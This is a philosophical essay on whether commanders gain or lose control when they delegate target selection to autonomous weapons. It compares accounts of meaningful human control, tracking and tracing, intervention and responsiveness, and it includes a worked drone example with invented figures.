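Di Nucci claims that people gain control by delegating. McFarland and Wood argue only that people can keep control when a weapon selects the targets, and Himmelreich argues that the commander has enough control to be responsible. Wood says that tighter limits give tighter control, but he is comparing different ways of using an autonomous weapon, not the weapon with a human crew.

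Their reasons also differ. Di Nucci relies on the delegate being better at the task. Wood thinks the commander can control the anti-tank weapon in his example if she knows about its fault and works around it, even though the weapon is worse than most people at recognising a bulldozer. If a weapon identified tanks better than any soldier but its users had no idea when it would fail, Di Nucci's reasoning suggests that they would gain control by using it, while on Wood's account they wouldn't have meaningful control.

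Di Nucci and Wood would probably also disagree about deferring to experts. Di Nucci counts it as a way of exercising control, but Wood thinks an analyst who simply defers to a machine has stopped making meaningful choices, even if the machine is often right.

The more modest claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to answer someone who says that nobody controls an autonomous weapon. But a commander may still lose something by using one. She could give a human drone crew the same area, hours and target rules, and the crew could also look at each vehicle before firing. The limits alone therefore can't make up for losing that check. A defender would also have to argue that the crew would choose targets worse than the weapon does, or that jamming would stop the crew from choosing at all.

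### Weapons that learn in use

A weapon's software can finish learning before deployment or go on learning in the field. McFarland's original argument covers both, because people write the learning procedure too. A reader of his ICRC post objected that programmers can't control what they can't anticipate. The reply beneath the post was that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn and verify that every learned behaviour would stay within legal and ethical bounds. According to the same reply, however, some questions remain open, such as whether the weapon would need a new legal review after each significant change, and the answers could change the debate.

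Wood excludes these weapons from his argument. He calls people's ultimate control over the programs a "crucial assumption" and says it rules out learning in the field. He adds that armed forces probably should not deploy such weapons at all. Seumas Miller is less strict, arguing that under some restricted conditions, self-learning weapons need not be morally unacceptable because they are unpredictable.

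Miller's position is plausible for some limits. A drone with fuel for one hour can't reach a village two hours away, whatever it has learned. A separate timer can switch it off, and learning won't make its warhead bigger. A limit on target type is less secure, because the software that applies it may be the software that is changing. A learning weapon might therefore pose a small and well-understood risk over an empty stretch of sea, but not near a building site.

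Armed forces might accept a learning weapon because it has performed well, even if they can't predict everything it will do. McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, notes that people who develop AI often aim for trust, which allows for some uncertainty about a system's behaviour, while people discussing the law usually call for control. Such trust may be reasonable, but it doesn't meet Wood's requirement of foresight.

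### Surprises inside the permitted area

A commander may choose an empty road, only for refugees to start using it an hour after launch. Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody concludes from this that the rifleman lacked control. He accepts that users must take more precautions as the time and distance between release and impact grow, and he thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate.

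That reply is sensible, but it restricts the argument considerably. A bullet is in the air for perhaps a second or two, whereas a loitering weapon may search for hours. Advance limits therefore work best for short missions in places the commander knows well, and less well for long patrols, where an autonomous weapon might otherwise be most useful. McFarland points out that the law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances change. He thinks that attackers can sometimes rely on an autonomous weapon to meet such duties, but that other cases may require much direct human involvement.

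Himmelreich would say the commander could foresee that something might go wrong. Armed forces will test a weapon and tell her how often it fails, and the more that is at stake, the more she ought to find out. But the failure rate in tests reliably predicts the failure rate in battle only if the battlefield resembles the tests, and the enemy has a strong incentive to make it different.

Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the weapons' sensors no longer recognise them as targets. This harms no civilians, but the commander's drones fly past the tanks she wanted them to destroy. In the scenario, her side updates the software. Lawyers may then have to review the new version while the enemy prepares its next countermeasure. An enemy could also exploit the limits themselves, for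 example by sending its tanks across the bridge during the day if the drones attack only at night.

### The assumption of good faith

Wood assumes that the states and companies developing and deploying these weapons are at least trying to obey the law. He argues that rules wouldn't matter to actors in bad faith, so there would be no point in asking what meaningful human control requires of them.

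This seems too quick. Many rules are written with cheating in mind and work because others can detect it, but limits set in advance are hard to check from outside. An inspector can count a country's drones, but she can't easily tell what search area a commander entered last night or how high the software's confidence score had to be before it attacked.

Commanders can also set poor limits in good faith. An officer who is losing a battle may persuade herself that the farmers have left and extend the permitted area into their fields. Wood answers this by requiring competence as well as good intentions, and he says that his argument isn't necessarily a case for using autonomous weapons. He has shown that a careful commander can control an autonomous weapon through the limits she sets, but not how often commanders will be that careful.

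## The argument that delegation erodes control over life-and-death decisions

Suppose the commander at the bridge is as careful as anyone could ask. She has kept her drone away from the farms and the building site and set it to stop searching at 4 a.m. At 2 a.m. it destroys a tank and kills the people inside. She accepted in advance that an attack like this might happen, but nobody decided on this particular one at the time, and many critics of autonomous weapons think a person should have.

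People who make this argument usually say that the delegator gives up "meaningful human control". According to Wood, Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. Moyes wanted a robust definition of meaningful human control "over individual attacks" at the centre of efforts to prohibit these weapons, but he and his colleagues offered little more than a sketch of one. The phrase still caught on, perhaps because governments that disagreed about a ban could all say they favoured human control. Researchers now also use it in work on medicine and driverless cars. Diplomats at the United Nations have switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older wording too political.

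The word "meaningful" excludes control that exists only in name. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat the example of a person whose whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. She is in the loop, and the weapon may never fire without her, but she has neither the information nor the options to make a real difference. Critics therefore want more than a human presence, though they disagree about what else control requires.

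### Controlling an operation and controlling each attack

A commander can control an operation without controlling any particular attack in it. The campaign group Human Rights Watch argued in 2016, in a passage that Wood quotes, that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro also insist that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

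Control over each attack matters because the facts can change from one to the next. Three tanks might reach the bridge, one firing, one with a white sheet tied to its gun, and one stopped beside a crowded bus. The commander's order to destroy any tank before dawn covers all three, but a person who decided on each attack separately could treat them differently.

Wood objects that some definitions of meaningful human control are bans in disguise. If autonomous weapons are permissible only under meaningful human control, and such control requires a person to direct each attack, then no off-the-loop weapon is permissible. The definition has settled the matter before anyone has looked at what a particular weapon does. (Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have also called openly for a ban, as he acknowledges, so the disguise isn't a very thorough one.)

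He also points to weapons that hardly anyone wants to prohibit. Some ships and bases have systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and some armoured vehicles can destroy a rocket in flight. These often fire without a human in or on the loop, because a person would take too long. A rule requiring human control of every attack would forbid them, along with some automatic defences against cyberattacks.

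The term "individual attack" is also unclear. Some munitions release several warheads that strike separate targets, and the crew can't foresee the exact conditions when the warheads disperse. If every strike counts as an attack, the rule would catch even weapons with no autonomy. The law of war doesn't help the critics, because its technical sense of "attack" can cover a larger, concerted effort.

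Missile defences show that the rule should not cover every weapon. They do less to answer the concern behind it, because a critic could exempt systems that fire only at incoming munitions and still demand a human decision before any attack on a vehicle with people inside. It is harder to settle what counts as an attack. Anyone writing such a rule would have to specify whether a commander who orders the destruction of a column of ten tanks has decided on one attack or ten.

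Some critics have asked for something broader than a decision on each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the United Nations talks that September, endorsed a draft text that treats human control as a combination of measures. These include a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, space and the number of engagements, a guarantee that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Wood could accept most of this list, but the Harpy would not meet the deactivation requirement. Human Rights Watch was supporting a compromise and still wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, so its statement doesn't show that it has abandoned its earlier argument.

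Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Moyes, has since said that it concerns the processes and rules that people create and govern, and that it was never an argument for direct physical control of weapons. If critics mean the same thing by the term, they and Wood agree that people can exercise control through rules but disagree about which rules are enough.

### Not knowing when, where or why

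The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that because an autonomous weapon starts attacks by itself, its user is to some degree uncertain about "exactly when, where and/or why" an attack will happen.

On the ICRC's account, a person decides to use force only if what she intends is closely enough connected to what the weapon does in a specific attack. Being able to predict the weapon's behaviour provides that connection. The remote crew of a Reaper can say which lorry they are about to hit and why they chose it, but the commander at the bridge can say only that her drone will attack things its software classifies as tanks. If the software has learned its own way of recognising tanks, she may not know which features will trigger an attack.

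The ICRC thinks that whether an autonomous weapon is under human control depends on how long it operates, how far it can move, its task and its surroundings, and above all on whether it targets people or objects.

Wood extends his point about grenades to fragmentation bombs. He thinks a bomber crew controls its bombs even though it can't predict where each fragment will fly. If a bomb's effects are too hard to limit, using it fails to distinguish lawful targets from protected ones, which is a serious wrong but not a loss of control. A critic who says that unpredictability always removes control would also have to say that an archer loses control whenever the wind gusts.

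This is a good answer to the worry about when and where if the uncertainty is small, but it is less convincing about why. The crew aren't ignorant of the reason a fragment hits one man and misses another, because there is no reason. But the drone attacks some objects and not others because of features it detects. If the commander doesn't know that it mistakes a warm engine under a tarpaulin for a tank, she can't plan around the error. Wood would agree that she then lacks the understanding that control requires. He and the Red Cross disagree mostly about how often commanders can have that understanding, which philosophical examples can't settle.

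In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC supports a ban on using autonomous weapons when their effects in an attack can't be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people, and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

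The restriction to military objectives by nature reduces the uncertainty. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while an army is using it to carry soldiers. An hour later it may be back on its usual route, and a drone programmed to attack it cannot detect the change. A tank doesn't change its purpose this way, so a commander who sends a drone against tanks needs to know less about the circumstances at the moment of the strike.

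An enemy soldier who is a lawful target at midnight may no longer be one at 2 a.m., because he is too badly wounded to fight or has his hands up. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would lower the risk but not remove it, because surrendering tank crews would still be in danger. The ICRC claims only that the risk would be lower. Its proposals would allow some weapons that choose their own targets. Military radars are among its examples of permissible targets, so the Harpy might be allowed if its users met the other requirements.

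### Moral judgement inside a fast system

Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that putting a person back in charge of each attack would remedy the loss of control. She focuses on weapons that still include a person, such as those in the US Army's ATLAS programme. ATLAS aims to let the crew of a ground vehicle find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software lists objects of interest, and a crew member chooses among them.

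Schwarz thinks the crew are closer to being components of the system than people in control of a tool. The software has already determined what they will look at, how it will appear on the screen, and how long they have to respond.

Schwarz takes her standard for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To take moral responsibility for a decision, a person must see herself as answerable to others for it, know enough to foresee its likely results, and reach it by a process that is her own. Schwarz argues that fast, complex weapons make all three conditions harder to meet.

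People can deliberate slowly or judge automatically. Automatic judgement suits routine tasks, but people who rely on it ignore their doubts and don't look for missing evidence. Automation bias encourages it, and so does a screen prompt that allows only a few seconds to respond. Some defensive weapons, like the Phalanx gun on warships, finish the whole task in seconds, which leaves no time to deliberate.

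The crew may also know too little to question a recommendation. Schwarz compares the recommendation with an order from a human commander. A soldier probably knows something about his commander's training, habits and prejudices, and if an order seems to single out people with darker skin, he may have grounds to challenge it. Software can have a similar bias because of the data its developers used, but the crew see only a recommendation. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help. But developers keep updating the software, and a crew who have learned how one version fails may be wrong about the next.

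Schwarz's last worry is that, over the years, people who leave hard moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them. She calls this a "de-skilling of moral faculties", and thinks that killing should always trouble those who do it.

The argument about time and knowledge is convincing for systems like ATLAS. The argument about de-skilling is more speculative, since she cites no study that follows soldiers over years. It also needs a fair comparison with soldiers who fight without such systems, because a platoon under fire doesn't have much time for moral reflection either, and fear and exhaustion can impair judgement as badly as working from a screen does.

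Di Nucci would say that delegation frees attention that people could use for moral judgement. A crew who no longer have to scan the horizon could take longer over each target. The technology allows this, but the army wants ATLAS in order to attack faster. If the army uses all the time saved to attack sooner, the crew will have no more time to think than before, and possibly less.

Much of this criticism resembles Wood's account of analysts who hand their judgement over to software, but he would not extend it to a commander who sets careful limits before launch. Schwarz's point about time doesn't apply to that commander, but her point about knowledge does, because someone who plans an attack also needs to know what the software will mistake for a tank.

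### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a more exact account of what control requires, and they also start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds well enough to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone hurt in the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house, because his phobia doesn't respond to that reason. Someone who acts because of brainwashing doesn't meet the second condition, because the process that moves her belongs to somebody else.

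Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They turn responsiveness into a condition they call tracking and ownership into one they call tracing.

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off the television, and concludes that he is this year's champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Later that day he wins this year's final too. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it doesn't track the result, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

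A weapon tracks when both of these are true:

1. If the morally relevant facts at the target were different, the system would register the difference.
2. If the relevant people's moral reasons were different, the system would behave differently to match.

For instance, a system that tracks the presence of children at a target would register them if and only if they were there. If their presence is the commander's reason to hold fire, the system would also hold fire when it registered them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such a system need not be perfect, and that people would have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

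Good results alone don't prove tracking. One program could tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone might likewise score well in tests by responding to something that happens to appear near the tanks in those tests.

What people know also affects whether a system tracks. An experienced crew can still work out how much fuel they have from a gauge that always reads ten per cent too high, because they correct for the error, but the gauge will mislead a new crew. Similarly, a weapon that confuses bulldozers with tanks is less of a problem for a commander who knows about the error.

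Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold her responsible. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. No one has both kinds of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though everyone involved means well.

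### Why autonomous weapons fail the tracking test

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge that the robots of 2018 couldn't track the reasoning that the law of war requires, including whether an attack is necessary, whether the target is lawful, and whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. The robots also couldn't adapt well enough to what was happening around them. A machine that could tell soldiers from civilians would still have to recognise civilians who only appear to be taking part in armed resistance. A weapon that decides without supervision to attack in such surroundings is therefore not under meaningful human control.

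Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, which makes it easier to register facts. But a machine can recognise every person in a market square without weighing their lives against the value of destroying a lorry.

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict, and his counterexample is his office thermostat, which keeps the room at the 72°F he sets without tracking any moral reason. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to a meeting, Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat doesn't respond to that reason. He then imagines a more advanced thermostat that senses how warm he feels. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room. Even if he can change the setting only in the early morning, he says, the thermostat is under his control. He has simply failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.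 He adds that international law doesn't require any weapon to track reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their tracking condition to the people and the device together. A rifle doesn't track reasons, but the person holding it can until she fires, so together they can meet the condition. An ordinary thermostat meets it in the same way if its owner can turn the dial when a colleague walks in shivering.

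In the case where nobody can adjust the thermostat after early morning, Wood was negligent if he knew about the meeting, and it seems natural to say that he misused a device he controlled. If his colleague arrived unannounced, Wood did nothing wrong, but he still can't warm the room. He controls the thermostat in the sense that it follows his instructions, but he doesn't control whether his colleague gets ill. Refugees who wander into a drone's search area after launch are like the unexpected visitor. The tracking condition identifies what the commander then lacks, whether or not we call it "control".

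Autonomous weapons can also meet the condition more easily than it first appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers can satisfy it by simplifying the surroundings as well as by improving the machine. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists may be under control on a road without any. A commander who restricts her drone to an empty stretch of desert does much the same, so limits on place and time can help a weapon meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even allow that some defensive systems might be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

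Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account has the rather odd consequence that a weapon can come under better control because its user has become less conscientious. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't obey the law of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon is under his control, because it responds to everything he cares about. The same weapon might fail to track a conscientious commander's reasons, because it can't respond to some of them. They accept that the first commander has control, since they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acting well.

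### Whether Santoni de Sio changed his mind

Four years earlier, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci had defended delegation in a chapter they wrote together. The later article cites that chapter to support the idea that human control can extend through machines, and repeats that a person can have control without steering anything directly.

The chapter's test for control of drones requires a shut-down button, whereas the later test, tracking and tracing, doesn't require a button as such. A Harpy has no such button, so it would fail the chapter's test, but it might pass the later one if it were searching for warships' radars over an empty sea. A drone in a crowded town might have a button and still fail the tracking condition, because its operator can't tell when to press it.

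The texts also connect control to responsibility differently. In the chapter, a leader without a button may be responsible for drones that she doesn't control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want an account of control that explains why people are responsible, so they would look for her control at an earlier stage. This seems more like a revision of Santoni de Sio's view than a change of sides, since he and Di Nucci had proposed the button only tentatively.

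The conflict with Di Nucci's 2016 essay is greater, because his conclusion doesn't depend on the delegator's understanding or on what the drone responds to. Someone who accepts tracking and tracing has to check both before saying whether a commander has gained or lost control.

### Different weapons, different degrees of control

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think no single level of control suits every weapon. The Dutch government holds that control at the planning stage can be enough, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider too permissive. They also think forbidding all autonomy would be too strict, because it would rule out systems such as Iron Dome, which protects Israeli towns from rockets.

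They begin with what people are there to do. Someone must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Someone must be in a position to answer in court if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. And a moral agent, which a machine is not, must take the decisions that affect people's lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

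| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack as directed | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects targets | Approves each one before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can call off an attack |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets | Nothing after setting the mission's goals |

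How much human control a weapon needs depends on what it is for, where it operates and how it works. It needs more if it is used to attack rather than defend, targets people or operates near civilians. It also needs more if it learns, searches for hours or moves in a swarm, because its behaviour is then harder to predict.

Level 1 or 2 would be compulsory unless states agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider level 4 for defences that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. They might accept level 3 for targets that people had chosen during planning, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas. They reject level 5 unless the area and time are so narrow that a person has in effect chosen the target. The drone that may destroy any tank before dawn is at level 5. To move it to level 3, someone would have to approve each attack on a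 tank.

The history of the Brimstone missile supports their caution. Early versions could only search for targets by themselves, which Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick out the target with a laser. So at least one experienced military wanted more control than limits set in advance could provide in a war fought among civilians, though this doesn't show that it would have wanted more against a column of tanks in open country.

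This scheme mostly escapes Wood's complaint about bans in disguise, since it allows missile defences and is explicit about what it excludes. But supervision at level 4 may provide little control if the system fires within seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise that faster weapons could leave supervisors with only an illusion of control. States would then have to admit that some defences really operate at level 5, or give those defences up.

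Level 2, which counts as a high level of control, has a similar difficulty. A person at this level chooses from a list of suggested targets, as the ATLAS crew do, and Schwarz doubts that the crew can exercise moral judgement. The scale describes who performs which task, but it can't show how much thought the person puts into it. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want training, and software that can explain its suggestions in terms people understand.

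### Dignity

If a drone attacked exactly the people the commander would have attacked had she been there, it would be hard to say that she lacked control over who died. Some critics would still object, because they think that being selected and killed by a machine is an affront to human dignity.

The ICRC describes this as a concern about both whether people die and how they die, including how the decision to kill them comes about. Robert Sparrow explains more fully that even in war, we must acknowledge that our enemies are persons, and a decision to kill one of them has to be compatible with our relationship to them as persons. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in a sense nobody decides whether the person attacked should live.

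The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a machine following its program doesn't disrespect anyone, just as a lion doesn't disrespect the animal it hunts. That may be true of the machine, but a drone, unlike a lion, has a commander who sends it, and the critic can say that the commander disrespects the target.

Wood's view that machines never decide anything suggests a better reply. If he is right, the commander has decided that any enemy in a certain place will die, so there is a human intention behind each death, though a general one. Artillery crews have the same kind of intention when they shell a trench without considering the individual men in it, and most people who accept war accept artillery. A critic could answer that the drone, unlike a shell, examines a man and classifies him as a target. People who agree about all the facts could still disagree about whether that makes his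 death more degrading.

If the objection succeeds, it is a reason not to delegate the choice of whom to kill, even where delegation strengthens control. It does not apply to a system that shoots down missiles, which carry no people, but it may apply to some extent to a drone that hunts tanks, because there are people inside them.

The ICRC treats opinion polls as a possible sign of the public conscience, which has a recognised place in the law of war. It reports that polls up to 2018 suggested general opposition to autonomous weapons, and a stronger reaction to them than to remote-controlled ones. But people might oppose autonomous weapons because they find them degrading or because they expect them to hit the wrong targets, and more accurate drones would reassure only the second group.

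## What would count as having more control

Two people can agree about everything a drone does and still disagree about whether its commander gained control by sending it. Both may accept that control is the power to make something go as one intends, but this definition doesn't provide a way to compare amounts of control. Miller (2025) treats control over autonomous weapons as a matter of degree, so that unpredictable behaviour can reduce it without ending it, but this leaves open what the degrees measure.

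People in this dispute rely on at least three measures:

1. Match: how often the outcome is the one the person intended.
2. Intervention: how far she can still stop or change what is happening.
3. Responsiveness: how far the result depends on her reasons, including reasons that arise after she has handed the task over.

A commander who sends drones against tanks does well on match if the drones hit the tanks. She does well on intervention if she can call them back, and on responsiveness if they would leave a tank alone once she had a reason to spare it. Drones often force a choice between match and intervention, but Di Nucci's example of a bicycle lock doesn't, since the bicycle stays put and he has the key.

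All three measure how effective someone's control is, but not whether she uses it in a morally right way, which Miller gives as another sense of "meaningful" control.

### Success and luck

A single match between what someone wants and what happens proves little about control, even though match seems the obvious measure. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted his enemy dead and his shot brought it about, but he didn't control the killing. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci attributes our reluctance to call the killing intentional to this lack of control.

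Counting over many attempts removes most of the luck. If the man fires a hundred similar shots, the pigs will perhaps bring about the result he intends once. But a high count isn't enough either. A man who intends the sun to rise every morning always gets what he intends, though he has no control over the sun. Match therefore has to be measured by comparing what happens when the person acts with what would have happened anyway. If the tanks were going to turn back before they reached the bridge, the commander's drones didn't give her control over whether they crossed.

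### Being able to step in

Philosophers who follow Davidson hold that a bodily movement is an action because of what caused it, such as a desire for light and a belief that flipping the switch will provide it. Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) proposes instead that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it is happening. Di Nucci takes up this test.

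Frankfurt gives the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. Frankfurt thinks the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio later used the same idea to distinguish control from controlling.

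The coasting driver supports the case for delegation only while he can still intervene. If his brakes and steering have failed without his noticing, the car may roll down the same road at the same speed and stop in the same place, but by Frankfurt's test he is no longer guiding it. A drone that nobody can call back is in much the same condition, however well it flies. This is consistent with Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio wanting drones to have a shut-down button.

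Frankfurt also asks who or what is guiding a movement. He calls a movement purposive if it would adjust to compensate for interference. A drone's dive would be purposive in this sense if the drone corrects for a gust of wind. But Frankfurt thinks that some purposive movements are guided by a mechanism rather than by the person, and the drone's corrections look like an example. Di Nucci could reply that a tennis player's trained arm also corrects itself without her attention, and we count those corrections as hers. Frankfurt was writing about people and their own movements, so his account doesn't settle whether a machine can belong to its user in the way an arm does.

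The ability to intervene also comes in degrees. A crew may be able to redirect a drone or only to crash it in a field, and they may have a minute to act or half a second. The words "more or less effectively" matter because a button that nobody could press in time adds very little control.

### Control without alternatives

John Martin Fischer, whose theory with Mark Ravizza lies behind Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, denies that control always requires the ability to make things go differently. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, separates regulative control, for which a person must have real alternatives, from guidance control, for which she needs none. (His "guidance" is therefore not the same as Frankfurt's, which does require an ability to intervene.)

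Suppose a driver turns right because she wants to visit her sister. Unknown to her, the steering would have locked if she had tried to turn left. She had no alternative, but she still seems to have controlled the turn, because she steered the car herself and for her own reason.

Frankfurt made cases of this sort famous in 1969, when he argued that a person can be morally responsible for what he did even if he couldn't have done anything else. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this view is incompatible with Frankfurt's 1978 guidance account. If Di Nucci is right, anyone who uses Frankfurt's work to explain control over drones has to choose between the two.

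On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the driver controls the turn because she is responding to reasons. If she had heard that her sister was in hospital across town, she would have tried to turn left.

A drone can therefore be responsive to its commander's wishes even when she can't intervene. If nobody can recall the drone, but it steers into an empty field whenever its camera shows a bus near the target, the result still depends to some extent on her wish to spare bus passengers.

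How much a drone can do this way depends on the kind of reason involved. A bus that arrives after launch is a new fact, but it falls under a reason the commander already had, and designers can provide for it if the sensors are good enough. A ceasefire at 1 a.m. gives her a reason she didn't have when she launched the drone, and it doesn't change how anything on the road looks. Unless the drone's instructions already allow for a ceasefire and it can detect one, someone has to send it that information. Responsiveness to new reasons like this depends on a working link, so a commander who gives up intervention usually gives up some responsiveness too.

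### A hundred drones under jamming

Suppose an army attacks the same kind of target in two ways while the enemy jams its radio links. It first sends 100 remotely piloted drones. It then sends 100 drones whose operators pick the target and hand control to software for the final dive. The figures are invented.

| Out of 100 drones | Remotely piloted | Automatic final approach |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hit the intended target | 32 | 75 |
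| Hit a wrong object | 1 | 5 |
| Fail | 67 | 20 |
| Could be recalled to the end | 40 | 0 |

Measured by match, the commander's control has increased a great deal, because her drones now hit the targets she intended 75 times instead of 32. Nearly all the gain comes from drones that would otherwise have lost their link and crashed or missed.

The improvement is smaller if she also intends to hit nothing else. Among the drones that hit something, 97% of the piloted ones and 94% of the automatic ones hit the right target. To destroy 30 targets, she would need about 94 piloted drones, with one expected wrong hit, or 40 automatic drones, with two. If she used 100 automatic drones instead of 100 piloted ones, she would destroy 43 more targets and make four more mistakes, or almost 11 extra targets per extra mistake. She can't decide whether that is acceptable by analysing control alone, because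 it depends on what the wrong objects are.

She has lost control if control means being able to intervene. The crews of 40 piloted drones could have called them off until the last moment, but no operator could call off an automatic drone after handover. The loss may be greater than the table suggests. A piloted drone without a link will usually miss, so the 33 that hit something were probably almost all among the 40 that still had a link. If so, the crews could have stopped nearly every hit by a piloted drone, while nobody could have stopped any of the 80 hits by the automatic drones.

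But the loss may last only a few seconds, because the operator can still call off an automatic drone until handover if the link is working. The commander can also intervene between launches. If the first ten drones all hit tractors, she can keep the other ninety on the ground.

Measuring responsiveness from the table requires one more assumption. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 attacks, a reason to spare the target arises after handover, for instance because the tank's crew climb out with their hands up. Suppose also, in the piloted drones' favor, that every piloted drone that hits something still has its link, and that the drone's crew always notice the surrender and break off.

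The piloted drones then hit about 26 targets that the commander still wants to hit and none that she would now spare. The automatic drones hit 60 that she still wants to hit and 15 that she would spare. Counting hits on the wrong objects as well, the piloted drones make about one unwanted hit and the automatic drones make 20. If the commander uses automatic drones instead of piloted ones, she now gains fewer than two wanted hits for each additional unwanted hit, compared with almost 11 before.

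Twenty in a hundred is much too high for a dive that lasts a few seconds. If such a reason arose in one attack in a hundred, the automatic drones would probably hit no more than one target that the commander wanted to spare. Twenty might not be too high for a weapon that searches alone for half the night. The arrangement in the table looks good mainly because a person chose the target just before the dive.

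The two sides would disagree less if they compared the outcome with what the commander would want at the moment of impact rather than what she wanted at launch. Match would then include much of what responsiveness was meant to add, and the automatic drones would score 60 instead of 75. That is still more than twice the piloted drones' score, so Di Nucci's conclusion would hold in this case, though by a smaller margin.

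Being able to intervene is still valuable on its own, because failure rates measured in tests may not hold in battle. A crew that can see the target and call off the attack doesn't need an accurate forecast of how often the software fails.

### Building a regulator

An automatic drone can do better partly because it receives information its commander doesn't. W. Ross Ashby worked out the general principle in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A regulator, in his sense, is anything that keeps some quantity where it should be despite disturbances. Ashby (1956) argues in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that making a regulator is itself an act of regulation, and that the regulator can have a greater capacity than its maker.

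Ashby illustrates this with a water bath that someone wants to keep at a steady temperature. It needs correcting 100 times a day for a year, each time by either warming or cooling. That comes to 36,500 choices between two options, or 36,500 bits. Instead of making every correction by hand, the owner builds a thermostat, which Ashby supposes takes 1,000 bits of choices. The owner gets 36,500 bits of correct choices from 1,000 bits of his own, so he has amplified his regulation about 36 times.

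In another example, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may fail if they run from room to room adjusting the controls. If machines are available, the men can build and maintain air-conditioners instead, and the job may become possible.

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how many different disturbances a regulator can counter. The law rules out simply magnifying that capacity, but people can supplement it from another source. A crane driver, for example, moves a lever, and power from coal or oil lifts the load. The mechanics likewise rely on whoever designed the machines, and on the rooms themselves, because each air-conditioner detects the temperature directly and no mechanic has to pass the reading on.

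This supports Di Nucci better than the bicycle lock does. When jamming cuts the link, the drone's camera still has the tank in view, and the drone can use the images without sending them through the commander. By choosing a few settings, she has obtained many corrections to the flight path that she could not have made herself.

It supports him by the measure of match, however. Ashby's owner knows what temperature he wants, and the thermostat succeeds by keeping the water there. If the owner realises in the afternoon that he needs cooler water, a thermostat he can't reach will keep the water at the old temperature. The twenty mechanics are better placed, because they keep working on the machines and can presumably change the settings.

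The figure of 36 also depends on repetition. Ashby says the thermostat saves effort because the disturbance repeats, so one design can deal with all 36,500 cases. Drones, however, face an enemy who looks for ways to fool them, and each new trick may call for more design work. Ashby also says that there need not be any amplification, and that a practical man compares the cost of building the machine with the cost of doing the job himself.

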